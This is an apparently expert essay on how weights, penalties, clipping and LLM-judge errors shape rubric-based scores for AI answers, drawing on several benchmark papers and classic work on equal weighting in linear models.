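Zhang and colleagues limit an answer's score on each dimension to between 0 and 100. A criterion earns 1 if the answer meets it, 0.5 if it meets it partly, 0 if it omits the point and −0.5 if it gets the point wrong. An answer that meets one of a dimension's four criteria and gets the other three wrong would score (1 − 1.5) ÷ 4, or −12.5 out of 100, which is raised to 0. An answer that gets all four wrong also scores 0, so in a dimension where errors are common, clipping can give a partly right answer the same score as a completely wrong one.

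### The cost of an error depends on the length of the checklist

A penalty of −5.00 lowers the score by 33 points out of 100 on a checklist with 15 attainable points, but by 10 on a checklist with 50. The expert who assigned the penalty may have had the same degree of harm in mind both times. To remove a third of the attainable points on the 50-point checklist, the penalty would have to be about −16.7, which is outside most scales in use.

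How much a penalty lowers a score depends partly on the checklist's length, which can vary widely within a benchmark. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with 16 to 77 criteria each, to test whether combining several models' answers beats the individual answers. Of DRACO's 3,934 criteria, 415 are negative, or about four per task. Law tasks average 28.5 positive criteria and finance tasks about 44. If the weights are similar in the two fields, the same penalty lowers a law score about one and a half times as much as a finance score, solely because the law checklists are shorter.

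A benchmark can remove this effect by pooling points, which means dividing the total points a model earned across all prompts by the total attainable, rather than averaging the percentages. A penalty of −5.00 then subtracts the same 5 points wherever it occurs, but prompts with long checklists count for more than prompts with short ones. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues report both figures, and their top two models rank in a different order on each. Kimi K3 leads on the average of percentages, 53.1% to 52.6%, while GPT-5.6 leads on pooled points, 54.3% to 52.9%. With only 31 prompts and gaps this small, it is fair to conclude that the two models are about equally good.

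Partial verdicts make penalties less abrupt. Wu and colleagues have the judge rate every criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present), and a penalty applies in proportion. In their example, a checklist has positive criteria worth 10 and 5 and a penalty of −10. The judge rates these 4, 2 and 3. The answer earns 12.5 points and loses 7.5, so it scores 5 of 15, or 33.3%. If the judge could only say that the fault was present or absent, the score would be 16.7% or 83.3%, and a borderline decision would move it by two thirds of the scale. (The formula is their own way of using DRACO's weights, so their scores aren't comparable with results from other scoring methods.)

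They also split each score into the points an answer earned and the points it lost to penalties. Without this split, an answer that found very little can get the same score as one that found a lot but lost points for errors. A developer would fix those two problems in different ways.

### Paying twice for one mistake

Akyürek and colleagues tell their experts not to repeat a criterion, but a positive criterion and a penalty can lower the score twice for the same mistake without looking like duplicates. Suppose the ibuprofen checklist also had a penalty of −5.00 for "states that the combination is safe". An answer that never mentions bleeding would miss the 5 points for the warning. An answer that calls the combination safe would miss those points and lose 5 more, so one wrong sentence would lower the score by 10 of 15 points, or 67 out of 100.

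In a sample question from *LEXRUBRIC*, three people have a claim on the same car. One holds a mortgage on it, one holds it as a pledge, and a repairer has kept it because nobody paid the bill. An answer earns 10 points for giving the correct order of payment and 8 for explaining that the repairer comes first. A penalty applies if the answer puts the repairer below the others or reverses the order. An answer that puts the repairer last would therefore miss those 18 points and also incur the penalty because of one misunderstanding. Under the benchmark's own guidelines, experts should not assess the same legal point repeatedly.

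It can still be reasonable to deduct more for a wrong statement than for silence. A patient who reads that the combination is safe is worse off than one who reads nothing about it. But when a positive criterion covers the same issue, the penalty should be only the extra points an answer loses for being wrong rather than silent, not the total loss. If an expert wants the false reassurance to lower the score by 5 points in total, the missed warning already does that, and the penalty should be 0. If the total should be 8, the penalty should be −3.00.

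Double counting is clearer when a checklist gives 5 points for stating the bleeding risk and takes off 5 for failing to state it. Any answer that misses the first criterion triggers the second, so the pair can't distinguish an answer that omits the risk from one that gets it wrong. The second criterion only widens the gap between answers with and without the warning from 5 points to 10. An expert who wants that gap should drop the second criterion and give the first a weight of 10.

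Zhang and colleagues avoid pairs by giving one criterion several outcomes. An omission scores 1 unit lower than a correct statement, and an error scores 1.5 units lower. The extra half unit for errors affects some tasks far more than others. In staging, the models got 48.2% of the decision criteria wrong and omitted 3.1%, so the extra deduction lowered the average decision score by about 24 points out of 100 before clipping restored some of them. In the initial work-up, where the model recommends further tests, the models omitted 33.4% and got only 0.3% wrong, so the extra deduction lowered the score by less than a fifth of a point.

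Staging would look harder than the work-up even without the deduction. The models fully or partly met at most 48.7% of the decision criteria for staging, compared with 66.3% for the work-up. But much of the gap between the two scores comes from the choice to deduct 1.5 for an error, and a different deduction would have made the models look better or worse at staging.

### How a judge can misread a penalty

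A verdict of "met" counts against an answer if the criterion is a penalty, but in its favor on every other criterion. In *Autorubric*, for example, the possible verdicts on a yes-or-no criterion include MET and UNMET. A good answer should get MET on the positive criteria and UNMET on the penalties. A language model that mistakenly treats MET as praise will reverse the verdicts on the penalties.

Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* that their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sometimes returned 1 for a report that had avoided the fault. For each criterion with a negative weight, they therefore added a reminder to the prompt that "this is a negative criterion", that a score of 1 is correct only if the description is true of the report, and that a report without the described content should get 0. They don't say how often the judge had made the mistake or how much the reminder helped.

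The wording of a criterion can make a reversal more or less likely. Suppose a penalty reads "does not advise the user to ask a doctor". If an answer leaves out that advice, the correct verdict is "yes, it does not", which even a person can easily get wrong. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this double negative by phrasing every criterion as a check for something present in the answer.

That solution can wrongly penalize an answer that mentions a mistaken approach only to rule it out. One of their examples of a penalty is "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a question to which that section of US tax law is irrelevant. Read literally, this would also penalize an answer that briefly explains why Section 355 doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues tell their judge to distinguish endorsing a claim from quoting it to reject it. On the ibuprofen checklist, the same instruction would protect an answer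 that says "don't just take 400 mg and hope for the best".

An answer can also benefit when a judge can't tell whether a penalty applies. Judges in *Autorubric* can return a third verdict for criteria they can't assess, and one setting then skips those criteria. Skipping a positive criterion removes its weight from the attainable points, but skipping a penalty subtracts nothing and leaves the attainable points unchanged, so the answer gets the same score as if the judge had decided the fault was absent.

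### Agreement rates don't reveal reversed verdicts

Several of these evaluations compare their judge with human experts, but their main agreement figures combine positive and negative criteria. In *LEXRUBRIC*, the judge agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of criteria. Zhang and colleagues found 80.12% agreement between their judge and three physicians, compared with 84.02% among the physicians. Akyürek and colleagues found that their judge agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

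A judge could reach figures like these while getting every penalty wrong. In a set with the same mix as DRACO, about 10.5% of the criteria are negative. A judge that reversed all of them and got everything else right would still agree with the experts about 89.5% of the time, which is higher than either percentage above.

Zhang and colleagues report agreement of 91.17% for safety, 84.80% for faithfulness, and between 68.95% and 77.67% for the other three dimensions. The safety and faithfulness criteria have two possible verdicts and the others have up to four, so there are fewer ways to disagree on safety and faithfulness. These criteria are also requirements rather than penalties, so "met" is always favorable and gives the judge no reason to get confused. The higher agreement on them may therefore not mean that judges are good at spotting faults.

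A proper check would report agreement on negative criteria separately and include enough answers that contain the faults. Most answers avoid any particular fault, so a judge that never detected that fault would still be right most of the time on a random sample. *Autorubric* requires a written reason for every verdict, which also helps, because a verdict of MET with the reason "the answer avoids giving a dose" is easy to recognise as a reversal.

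### What a reversed verdict costs

On the worked checklist, a wrong verdict on the penalty moves the score by 33 points out of 100, five times as much as a wrong verdict on a light criterion. X drops from 0.67 to 0.33 if the judge penalizes it for an error it didn't make, and X plus the error rises from 0.33 to 0.67 if the judge misses the error. If the judge makes both mistakes, the answer that gives the dose outscores the one that doesn't by 33 points.

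Occasional reversals do less damage. If the judge reverses the penalty at random in a share q of cases, the average gap between the two answers is about 33 × (1 − 2q) points. It is about 27 points when q is 10%, 17 points when q is 25%, and 0 when q is 50%. Above 50%, the answer with the error scores higher on average.

False alarms also lower scores. If the judge wrongly reports a dose in 5% of the answers that don't contain one, the average score of all dose-free answers falls by 1.7 points. This affects all careful models about equally, so it distorts the scores more than the ranking.

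The same calculation applies when the score is a reward in training. Random reversals weaken the incentive to avoid the fault, but the reward still discourages it on average if the judge is right more than half the time. A judge that consistently misreads one penalty is a more serious problem, because every answer with the fault then gets a higher reward than it would without the fault. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this error, although it does average out random ones.

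## How much a criterion actually changes a ranking

If every answer to the ibuprofen question states the bleeding risk, the 5.00 points for doing so raise every score equally and leave the order unchanged. If only 70% of the answers tell the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, the 5.00 points for that advice give those answers a large advantage over the rest. The two criteria have the same stated weight, but their effective weights, the amounts they contribute to the differences between scores, are very different.

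### Weight and pass rate

Call the share of answers that meet a criterion its pass rate, p. A criterion of weight w adds w points to those answers and 0 to the rest, so it adds w × p on average. Answers that meet it end up w × (1 − p) above that average, and the others end up w × p below it. To get the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, square these distances, average them over all the answers, and take the square root:

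effective weight = √(p × w²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × w²p²) = w × √(p(1 − p))

| Pass rate | Effective weight of a 5.00 criterion | Effective weight of a 1.00 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.500 | 0.500 |
| 80% | 2.000 | 0.400 |
| 90% | 1.500 | 0.300 |
| 99% | 0.497 | 0.099 |

A 5.00 criterion that 99% of answers meet therefore spreads the scores about as much as a 1.00 criterion that half of them meet. The formula is symmetrical, so a 5.00 criterion that only 1% of answers meet has the same effect.

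Here is the ibuprofen checklist with invented pass rates. If the verdicts are independent, the squares of the effective weights add up to the variance of the total (the square of its standard deviation). The last column gives each criterion's share of that variance.

| Criterion | Stated weight | Share of answers it applies to | Effective weight | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the bleeding risk | 5.00 | 99% | 0.50 | 3% |
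| Advises asking first | 5.00 | 70% | 2.29 | 73% |
| Each of the five extras | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 | 3% (17% together) |
| Gives a dose | −5.00 | 2% | 0.70 | 7% |

Nearly three quarters of the variation comes from one criterion, and the bleeding warning affects the ranking no more than naming paracetamol does. MBABench-2.0 discounts the stated weights of criteria that an agent can largely meet by leaving the workbook unchanged, partly because those points are so easy to get.

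A criterion's pass rate depends on which answers are graded. If weaker models took the same test and only 60% of their answers mentioned bleeding, the effective weight of that criterion would rise from 0.50 to 2.45, even though the checklist stayed the same.

The formula also describes individual answers, whereas a benchmark usually compares averages. Suppose two models each meet a criterion weighted 1.00 half the time. The criterion spreads the scores of their individual answers as much as it can, but adds nothing to the gap between their averages. A criterion contributes w × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ attainable points to that gap, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' pass rates.

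### Criteria that go together

Five independent 1.00 criteria, each with a pass rate of 50%, have a joint spread of √(5 × 0.25), or 1.12 points. If answers always meet all five or none, the joint spread is 2.50, exactly that of a single 5.00 criterion with the same pass rate. The appendix of *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* gives a formula that covers the cases in between. For m criteria with a weight of 1, the same variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

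variance of the sum = σ² × (m + (m² − m) × ρ)

The paper applies this formula to errors in verdicts, but it also holds for the verdicts themselves. With five criteria and a moderate correlation of 0.5, the joint spread is 1.94, more than half of the way from 1.12 (no correlation) to 2.50 (perfect correlation).

Overlapping criteria are an obvious cause of correlation. In an example from Yang and colleagues about longer opening or working hours, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks. Another answer is less informative but scores higher with equal weights, because its recommendation meets three overlapping criteria.

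Criteria can also be correlated without overlapping. The five extras on the ibuprofen checklist cover separate facts, but a long answer is likely to include most of them and a short one hardly any. If every answer included either all five extras or none, they would account for 51% of the variance in the table above, compared with 45% for the two heavy criteria combined. A reader who saw only the weights would think the extras were minor details.

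Statisticians know this problem from composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and Rankings*, measured a variable's importance by how much the variance of the index would shrink, on average, if the variable were held fixed. This measure reflects both the variable's spread and its correlation with the other variables. They applied it to six indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found large differences between the importance the developers declared and the importance they measured. In many cases, because of correlations in the data, the developers could not have achieved the importance they wanted with any choice of weights.

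Each of the five extras on the ibuprofen checklist has a stated weight of 1.00 out of 15. If every answer met either all five or none, each extra would have an importance of 51% by this measure, because knowing the verdict on one would reveal the other four.

### How RRD reduces the weight of correlated criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation* proposes recursive rubric decomposition (RRD). A language model writes criteria from eight sample answers, splits any criterion that more than two of the answers meet, and removes criteria that overlap. On one benchmark, this increased the average checklist from 7.4 criteria to about 20. RRD then sets the weights without asking anyone which criteria are important.

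The weights come from the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each criterion's verdicts vary and how far each pair of criteria vary together. RRD sets

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) × **1**

where **1** is a column of ones. This is called whitening. It converts the verdicts into new quantities that are uncorrelated and have the same spread, then weights those equally.

Take the five criteria with pass rates of 50%, plus a sixth that is unrelated to them and has the same pass rate. If the sixth gets a weight of 1, each of the five gets 1 ÷ √(1 + 4ρ):

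| Correlation among the five | Joint spread with weights of 1 | RRD weight of each | Joint spread with RRD weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.12 |
| close to 1 | 2.50 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

Whitening greatly reduces the group's influence, to that of five independent criteria. But if the five are really one requirement in different words, they still spread the scores 2.24 times as much as the sixth criterion does, so the earlier step that removes overlapping criteria has to eliminate the true duplicates.

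Pass rates matter too. If criteria are uncorrelated, RRD's formula divides each weight by the criterion's spread, so all the effective weights are equal. A criterion with a 99% pass rate gets about five times the weight of one with a 50% pass rate. This is sensible if the rare failures are serious, but unhelpful if the criterion is trivial. Splitting criteria that most sample answers meet should make such cases less common.

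The formula also requires Σ to be invertible, and a matrix for 20 criteria estimated from only eight answers isn't. Anyone using the formula needs more answers than criteria, or a statistical correction.

The argument for these weights starts from an upper limit on the probability that the checklist prefers the worse of two answers. This limit falls as (w·μ)² ÷ (wᵀΣw) rises, where μ contains each criterion's edge, or how strongly its verdicts favor the better answer. Estimating the edges requires human preferences, which are usually missing. The proof therefore assumes that every edge is positive after whitening and that there is no reason to expect any to be larger than the others. Equal weights in the whitened space are then the safest choice.

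Checklists with a few essential criteria don't fit that assumption well. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* acknowledges that importance weights from a language model can work when one criterion clearly dominates and the model identifies it. Yang and colleagues object that RRD's weights don't reflect importance at all, and *From Structure to Validity* found no consistent gain in accuracy from those weights.

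*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses a different kind of whitening, called Cholesky whitening, which processes the quantities in a fixed order and keeps from each only what the earlier ones can't explain. An overall preference score comes last, after the checklist's own dimensions. It can then reward qualities the checklist missed without rewarding twice those it covers, and it doesn't change the checklist dimensions. The order affects the result, whereas RRD treats all criteria alike.

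### Rare penalties and judge errors

A penalty of −5.00 for giving a dose, applied to 2% of answers, has an effective weight of 0.70 and lowers the average score by 0.7 points out of 100. But it lowers the score of each answer that gives a dose by 33 points, which will usually decide how that answer compares with any other.

This makes averages a poor guide to rare faults. Suppose a benchmark consists of prompts like this one. Model A gives a dangerous dose in 1% of its answers and model B in 4%, which lowers B's score by one point relative to A's. B can recover that point by naming an alternative painkiller in an extra 15% of its answers. Many people would still prefer A, but they would need to see the two error rates to make that choice.

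*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* clips average HealthBench scores to between 0 and 100 so that rare penalties don't skew the main reported score, although penalties this rare would seldom push an average below 0.

The judge's errors also change the score more as a criterion's weight increases. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, the typical (root-mean-square) error on a criterion of weight w is w × √0.05, which is 1.12 points for a weight of 5.00 and 0.22 for a weight of 1.00. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the whole ibuprofen checklist is about 2 points out of 15. The two heavy criteria and the penalty account for 94% of the variance of that error but only 75% of the points at stake.

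A higher weight makes the total depend more on one verdict. It doesn't make the criterion itself less reliable, because real differences grow by the same factor as errors. Splitting a 5.00 criterion into five parts at 1.00 would more than halve the error, provided the judge's mistakes on the parts are independent.

Judge errors can also make a criterion look more influential than it is. If 99% of answers state the bleeding risk and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, it will report a pass rate of about 94%. The effective weight calculated from its verdicts will be 1.18 rather than 0.50, and about five in six of the failures it reports will be false. Anyone who calculates effective weights from verdicts should therefore check how much of the spread comes from judge errors.

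*From Structure to Validity* measures a criterion's discriminative power as the variance in its scores when one judge scores different answers, and its instability as the variance when different judges score the same answer. A useful criterion has high discriminative power and low instability.

### When weights hardly matter

Psychologists worked out decades ago that the choice of weights often makes surprisingly little difference. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, looked at predicting an outcome by adding up several measures, after rescaling each to the same average and spread. He assumed that the measures are independent and that the best weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, with equal probability. Replacing them all with 0.5 then loses, by his calculation, k/96 of the variance on average, where k is the number of measures. (His integral leaves out a factor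 of two. The correct figure is k/48, or about 6% for three measures, which is still modest.)

Wainer also cites a 1938 theorem by Wilks that almost any set of weights gives the same predictions if there are enough measures, they correlate positively with each other, and each one points in the right direction.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) includes an example from admissions at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted sum of students' test scores, previous grades and the selectivity of their earlier college had a correlation of 0.48 with later faculty ratings. With weights fitted to the data, the correlation was 0.38 for students not used in the fitting. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, but that comparison could include only 23 of the 111 students.

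Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look for and whether it counts for or against, but bad at combining the information. For checklists, this would mean trusting experts to write the criteria and worrying less about whether they give one a weight of 3 or 5.

A score can still predict well when one of its terms is subtracted. In another example, Dawes predicts marital happiness from a couple's rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting. Among 42 couples, all twelve unhappy ones argued more often than they had sex, while only two of the thirty happy ones did. A penalty works the same way, as long as the expert is right that the penalized item is a fault.

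The role of correlation is easy to see on the ibuprofen checklist. Score the same answers twice, once with the weights 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and once with equal weights, and assume that each criterion has a pass rate of 50% and the same correlation with every other:

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |

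If answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, the two sets of weights produce nearly the same order. The weights matter a lot when the criteria are unrelated or when answers that do well on one tend to do badly on another.

### Whether checklists meet the conditions

A checklist for a single prompt probably meets the condition about direction most of the time, since experts rarely misjudge whether a statement about drug safety is a merit or a fault. The judge can still reverse the direction, however. The condition about positive correlation is much more doubtful.

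Length can help an answer meet some criteria and hurt it on others. A criterion rewarding answers under 100 words, if added to the ibuprofen checklist, would tend to conflict with the five extras. In the extreme case, where two criteria have equal weights and every answer meets exactly one of them, all answers get the same total, and the slightest change to either weight decides whether short or long answers rank higher. Weights matter most in this situation because setting them means deciding what makes a good answer.

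The other reason is that a penalty may be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the rest of the checklist, even after its sign is correctly reversed to give credit for avoiding a fault. A longer answer has more opportunities both to earn points and to make mistakes, while an empty answer avoids every fault but earns no other points.

Dawes also requires that a higher value on one measure predict a better outcome whatever the values of the others. With checklists, how much meeting one criterion helps often depends on the other criteria. For example, a list of warning signs helps a user who knows about the bleeding risk, but it helps much less if the user has just read in the same answer that the combination is safe. The ordinary formula gives 1.00 in both cases.

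Even where the conditions hold, the old results don't transfer directly. Wainer rescales every measure to the same spread before adding them, while a checklist adds raw verdicts, whose spread depends on the pass rate. Giving every criterion a weight of 1.00 therefore matches his equal weights only if the pass rates are similar. His result also concerns average accuracy over many cases, and a small average loss can include a few very bad decisions. Answers X and Y swap places when the ratio of heavy to light weights changes from 3 to 10, even if the two sets of scores agree closely on other answers.

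*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested how much a ranking depends on the particular criteria used. It split each prompt's criteria into two random halves and ranked the same group of answers, sampled during training, once with each half. It did this with ordinary point totals and with a reward based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that models how test items relate to an underlying ability. On all four datasets, the two rankings agreed less when they used point totals than when they used the item response theory reward. The gap in agreement was 14 points on the prompts where point totals were least consistent and 1 point where they were most consistent.

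This suggests that point totals are fairly robust to the choice of criteria on some prompts and sensitive to it on others, as one would expect if correlations vary between checklists. It doesn't show which ranking is right, since a bad answer can score well on both halves of a checklist.

The equal-weights results are therefore more reassuring for comparing models over a large benchmark, where strong models may do better on most criteria, than for choosing between two answers to one question.

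### A criterion that every answer meets

By definition, a criterion with a low effective weight does little to distinguish today's answers. It may still be worth keeping, because a checklist can have other purposes, such as detecting when a model gets worse.

Suppose every answer from the current models states the bleeding risk, so the effective weight of that criterion is 0. A new version then omits the risk from 10% of its answers. If the criterion is still on the checklist, its pass rate drops from 100% to 90% and the average score on this prompt falls by 3.3 points. If somebody has removed the criterion because it didn't separate answers, the score doesn't change. A drop to 98% would lower the average by only 0.7 points, so it makes sense to also report the pass rates of safety criteria separately.

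RRD would classify this criterion as too broad and try to split it, because more than two of the eight sample answers meet it. That rule is reasonable for finding differences between good answers, but it would be a poor one for maintaining a safety test.

A large spread doesn't guarantee that a criterion is useful, either. "Has an even number of paragraphs" might have a pass rate of 50%, which gives it the highest possible effective weight for its points, and still have no connection to quality. *From Structure to Validity* reports a more realistic version of the problem. The researchers selected revised criteria by how well the criteria separated six trial answers and how closely two judges agreed on them. This produced the most discriminating and stable criteria of the four methods they compared, but 17.84% of the selected revisions failed a check of whether they were valid for the task.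 When the researchers applied that check before selecting, none failed, and the criteria kept just over half of the gain in discriminative power.

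## Whether assigned weights match importance and improve results

Giving a criterion 5.00 points implies that it matters five times as much as one worth 1.00. One way to check this is to ask other experts which criteria are essential and compare their answers with the weights. Another is to test whether the better of two answers gets the higher score more often with weights than without them.

### Comparing weights with a panel's votes

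Aich and colleagues, at the data company Snorkel AI, checked the weights on 60 expert-written checklists. Half came from GDPval, which tests AI on work from real occupations, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks.

Their panel was GPT-5.5 playing five experts that it had made up for each task. For an audit of emergency heart care, the five included the medical director of an ambulance service, a cardiologist and a compliance officer. Each one voted on whether each criterion was essential, and the votes gave every criterion a content validity ratio, a measure from a 1975 paper by Lawshe:

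content validity ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

With five voters, five votes give a ratio of 1, four give 0.6, three give 0.2 and two give −0.2. A criterion counts as core if its ratio is above 0, so it needs at least three votes.

For each checklist, they then calculated the rank correlation between the criteria's weights and their votes. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. On 12 checklists every criterion got the same number of votes, so there was no order to compare. On the other 48, the average correlation was 0.195, and on 10 of them it was negative, meaning that less essential criteria tended to have larger weights.

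The experts' weights agreed only weakly with the panel. The correlation was negative on 10 of the 48 checklists, but weak agreement alone could produce about that many. The checklists average roughly 15 criteria, and a rank correlation over 15 items typically varies by about 0.27 by chance. If the underlying correlation were 0.195 on every checklist, around 11 of the 48 would still come out negative. The negative correlations are therefore better evidence that the weights are noisy than that one expert in five ranks the criteria in the wrong order.

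It also isn't clear who was wrong when the weights and the votes disagreed. Human experts chose the weights, but a single language model cast all five votes, so the votes don't measure how much five real specialists would differ. Aich and colleagues repeated part of their study with three other models, but only to check that votes fall when someone deliberately makes criteria worse, and that check didn't cover the 10 checklists.

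### How much of the score survives a core failure

The same study gives an example of bad weighting that can be recognized without a panel. The task is to write a memo recommending whether to freeze something called Palisade for external review. One checklist gives 5 points each for the correct filename, a particular error figure and clear headings, but only 1 point for the right recommendation. A memo that gets only the recommendation wrong scores 15 of 16 points, or 94%. A better checklist gives 5 points for the recommendation, 3 for the error figure and 1 for the filename, so the same memo scores 4 of 9 points, or 44%.

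Failure score retention measures this problem as the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after a single core failure. For the ibuprofen checklist, it is 75% if the panel considers only the heavy items core. If three of the five simulated experts also voted that "asks which blood thinner the user takes", a criterion weighted 1.00, is core, it would rise to 95%, so one vote can change the measure by 20 points.

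The average on the 60 expert-written checklists was also 95%. A checklist with 15 equally weighted criteria, all core, would already have 93%, so this average is weaker evidence against the weights than it seems. Core criteria held 83.5% of the total weight on average, which reflects better on the same weights.

To see how the measures respond to weights that are definitely wrong, Aich and colleagues moved weight from core criteria to the others on 35 checklists, aiming for a quarter, half and then three quarters of the total:

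| Measure | Original | Quarter moved | Half moved | Three quarters moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.19 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −0.56 |
| Core criteria's share of the weight | 72% | 47% | 25% | 8% |
| Failure score retention | 95.6% | 97.4% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

The rank correlation drops as soon as the order of the weights is wrong and then barely changes, so it doesn't show how bad a checklist is. The core criteria's share of the weight is easier to interpret. Of 17 other quality measures, most of which use only the text of the criteria, 16 didn't change at all, so a reviewer who checks only the wording would probably miss the problem too.

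### Weights from pairwise comparisons

Assigning weights to a whole checklist at once is hard because each weight depends on all the others. Yang and colleagues propose Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), in which a language model judges only which of two criteria should count for more. The model is given the user's prompt and the full checklist but no answers. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference is kept only if it is the same both times.

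The preferences go into a table. If the first criterion is more important than the second, the entry is a fixed ratio α, and the entry for the reverse comparison is 1/α. If neither is more important, or the two orders disagree, both entries are 1. Suppose α is 3 and the model ranks the bleeding risk above the advice to ask first, and both above naming paracetamol:

| | Bleeding risk | Ask first | Paracetamol |
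|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding risk | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ask first | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Paracetamol | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The calculation starts by giving all three criteria the same weight. Each round multiplies every entry in the table by the current weight of the criterion in that column, then adds up the products in each row. The three sums, rescaled to add up to 1, are the new weights. The first round gives 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. The weights change less with each round until they settle at 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. These final weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights that another round would leave unchanged.

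No weights could match this table perfectly. If the bleeding risk is three times as important as asking first, and asking first is three times as important as paracetamol, the bleeding risk should be nine times as important as paracetamol, but the table has 3. The eigenvector is a compromise, with ratios of about 2.1 for the first two comparisons and 4.3 for the third. It keeps the right order as long as the preferences don't contradict each other. If paracetamol were ranked above the bleeding risk, the preferences would form a circle and all three weights would be 0.33.

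The table's largest eigenvalue shows how inconsistent the comparisons are. It is the factor by which a round multiplies the final weights before rescaling. With three criteria, it is 3 for a consistent table, 3.14 for the table above and 4.33 for the circle. If the amount above 3 is too large compared with that of random tables, the model reviews every pair again with its earlier reasons shown. The new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent.

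The researchers choose α, so the model never estimates how much more important one criterion is than another. The choice of α can decide which answer wins. Suppose the model ranks the two heavy ibuprofen criteria equally, and both above five equally ranked extras. Each heavy criterion then gets α times the weight of each extra, so Answer X beats Answer Y (which never advises asking first) only if α is above 5.

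### Does the weighted score pick better answers?

Yang and colleagues tested their weights on six sets of answer pairs in which people or a correctness check had already established the better answer. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. A method was right on a pair if the better answer scored higher, and a tie earned half credit.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from one direct request | RRD's weights | ICW | ICW's gain in points |
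|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.780 | 0.795 | 2.4 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 2.9 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 2.1 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 2.9 |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 1.3 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 4.2 |

The average gain over equal weights is 2.6 points. The paper's headline figure of 5.79% is the relative gain on Precise-IF, where accuracy rose by 4.2 points, from 0.720 to 0.762. On that benchmark, the weights reduced errors by about 15%.

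Asking a model for all of a training checklist's weights in one request takes the least compute, but it helped by only 0.2 points on average and lowered accuracy on two benchmarks. Using the coarser importance labels from Gunjal and colleagues, such as Essential and Optional, gained 1.5 points, as did averaging the weights from several requests. Apparently, language models can judge to some extent which criteria matter, but the numbers they give in a single request reflect this poorly.

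Comparing each pair of criteria in a separate request also seems to be important. When the model compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights. Pairwise comparison doesn't always produce a large gain, though. MAPLE, an earlier method that also compares criteria in pairs but doesn't check the comparisons for consistency, gained about 1 point on average.

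RRD gained 1.7 points from weights that ignore importance and reduce the influence of correlated criteria. Much of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from not counting the same quality several times. ICW also gets some of this benefit because it instructs the model to treat duplicate criteria and vague restatements of the task as less important.

### How far to trust the gains

Yang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated their results. On a set of 500 pairs, a gain of 1.3 points would be only six or seven pairs. But they report that accuracy changes little once α is at least 2, and that every such value they tried beats RRD on average across four of the benchmarks.

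Across five judges and six benchmarks, the paper's weights beat equal weights in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was ResearchQA with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, where accuracy fell from 0.583 to 0.580. The comparisons reuse the same pairs of answers, so they are not independent, but the improvement is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the judge used for the main results had the largest average gain. The average gain across the other four judges was 1.8 points.

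The choice of judge mattered far more than the choice of weights. On JudgeBench with equal weights, accuracy rose from 0.589 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.802 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. For a developer with a weak judge, replacing it is a better first step than adjusting the weights.

The method can also take a lot of computation. One round needs a separate request for every pair of criteria in both orders, which means 42 requests for the seven positive ibuprofen criteria and 16,512 for the 129 criteria in MBABench-2.0. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 read between about 40,000 and 186,000 tokens per prompt. The weights don't depend on the answers, so training can reuse them for many answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as healthcare, the model may not know enough to judge what is important.

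### Results in training

The same paper used the scores as rewards to train three small Qwen models with GRPO, which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, and all the weighting methods used the same checklists.

The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are corrected for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

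| Model | Before training | Equal weights | RRD's weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

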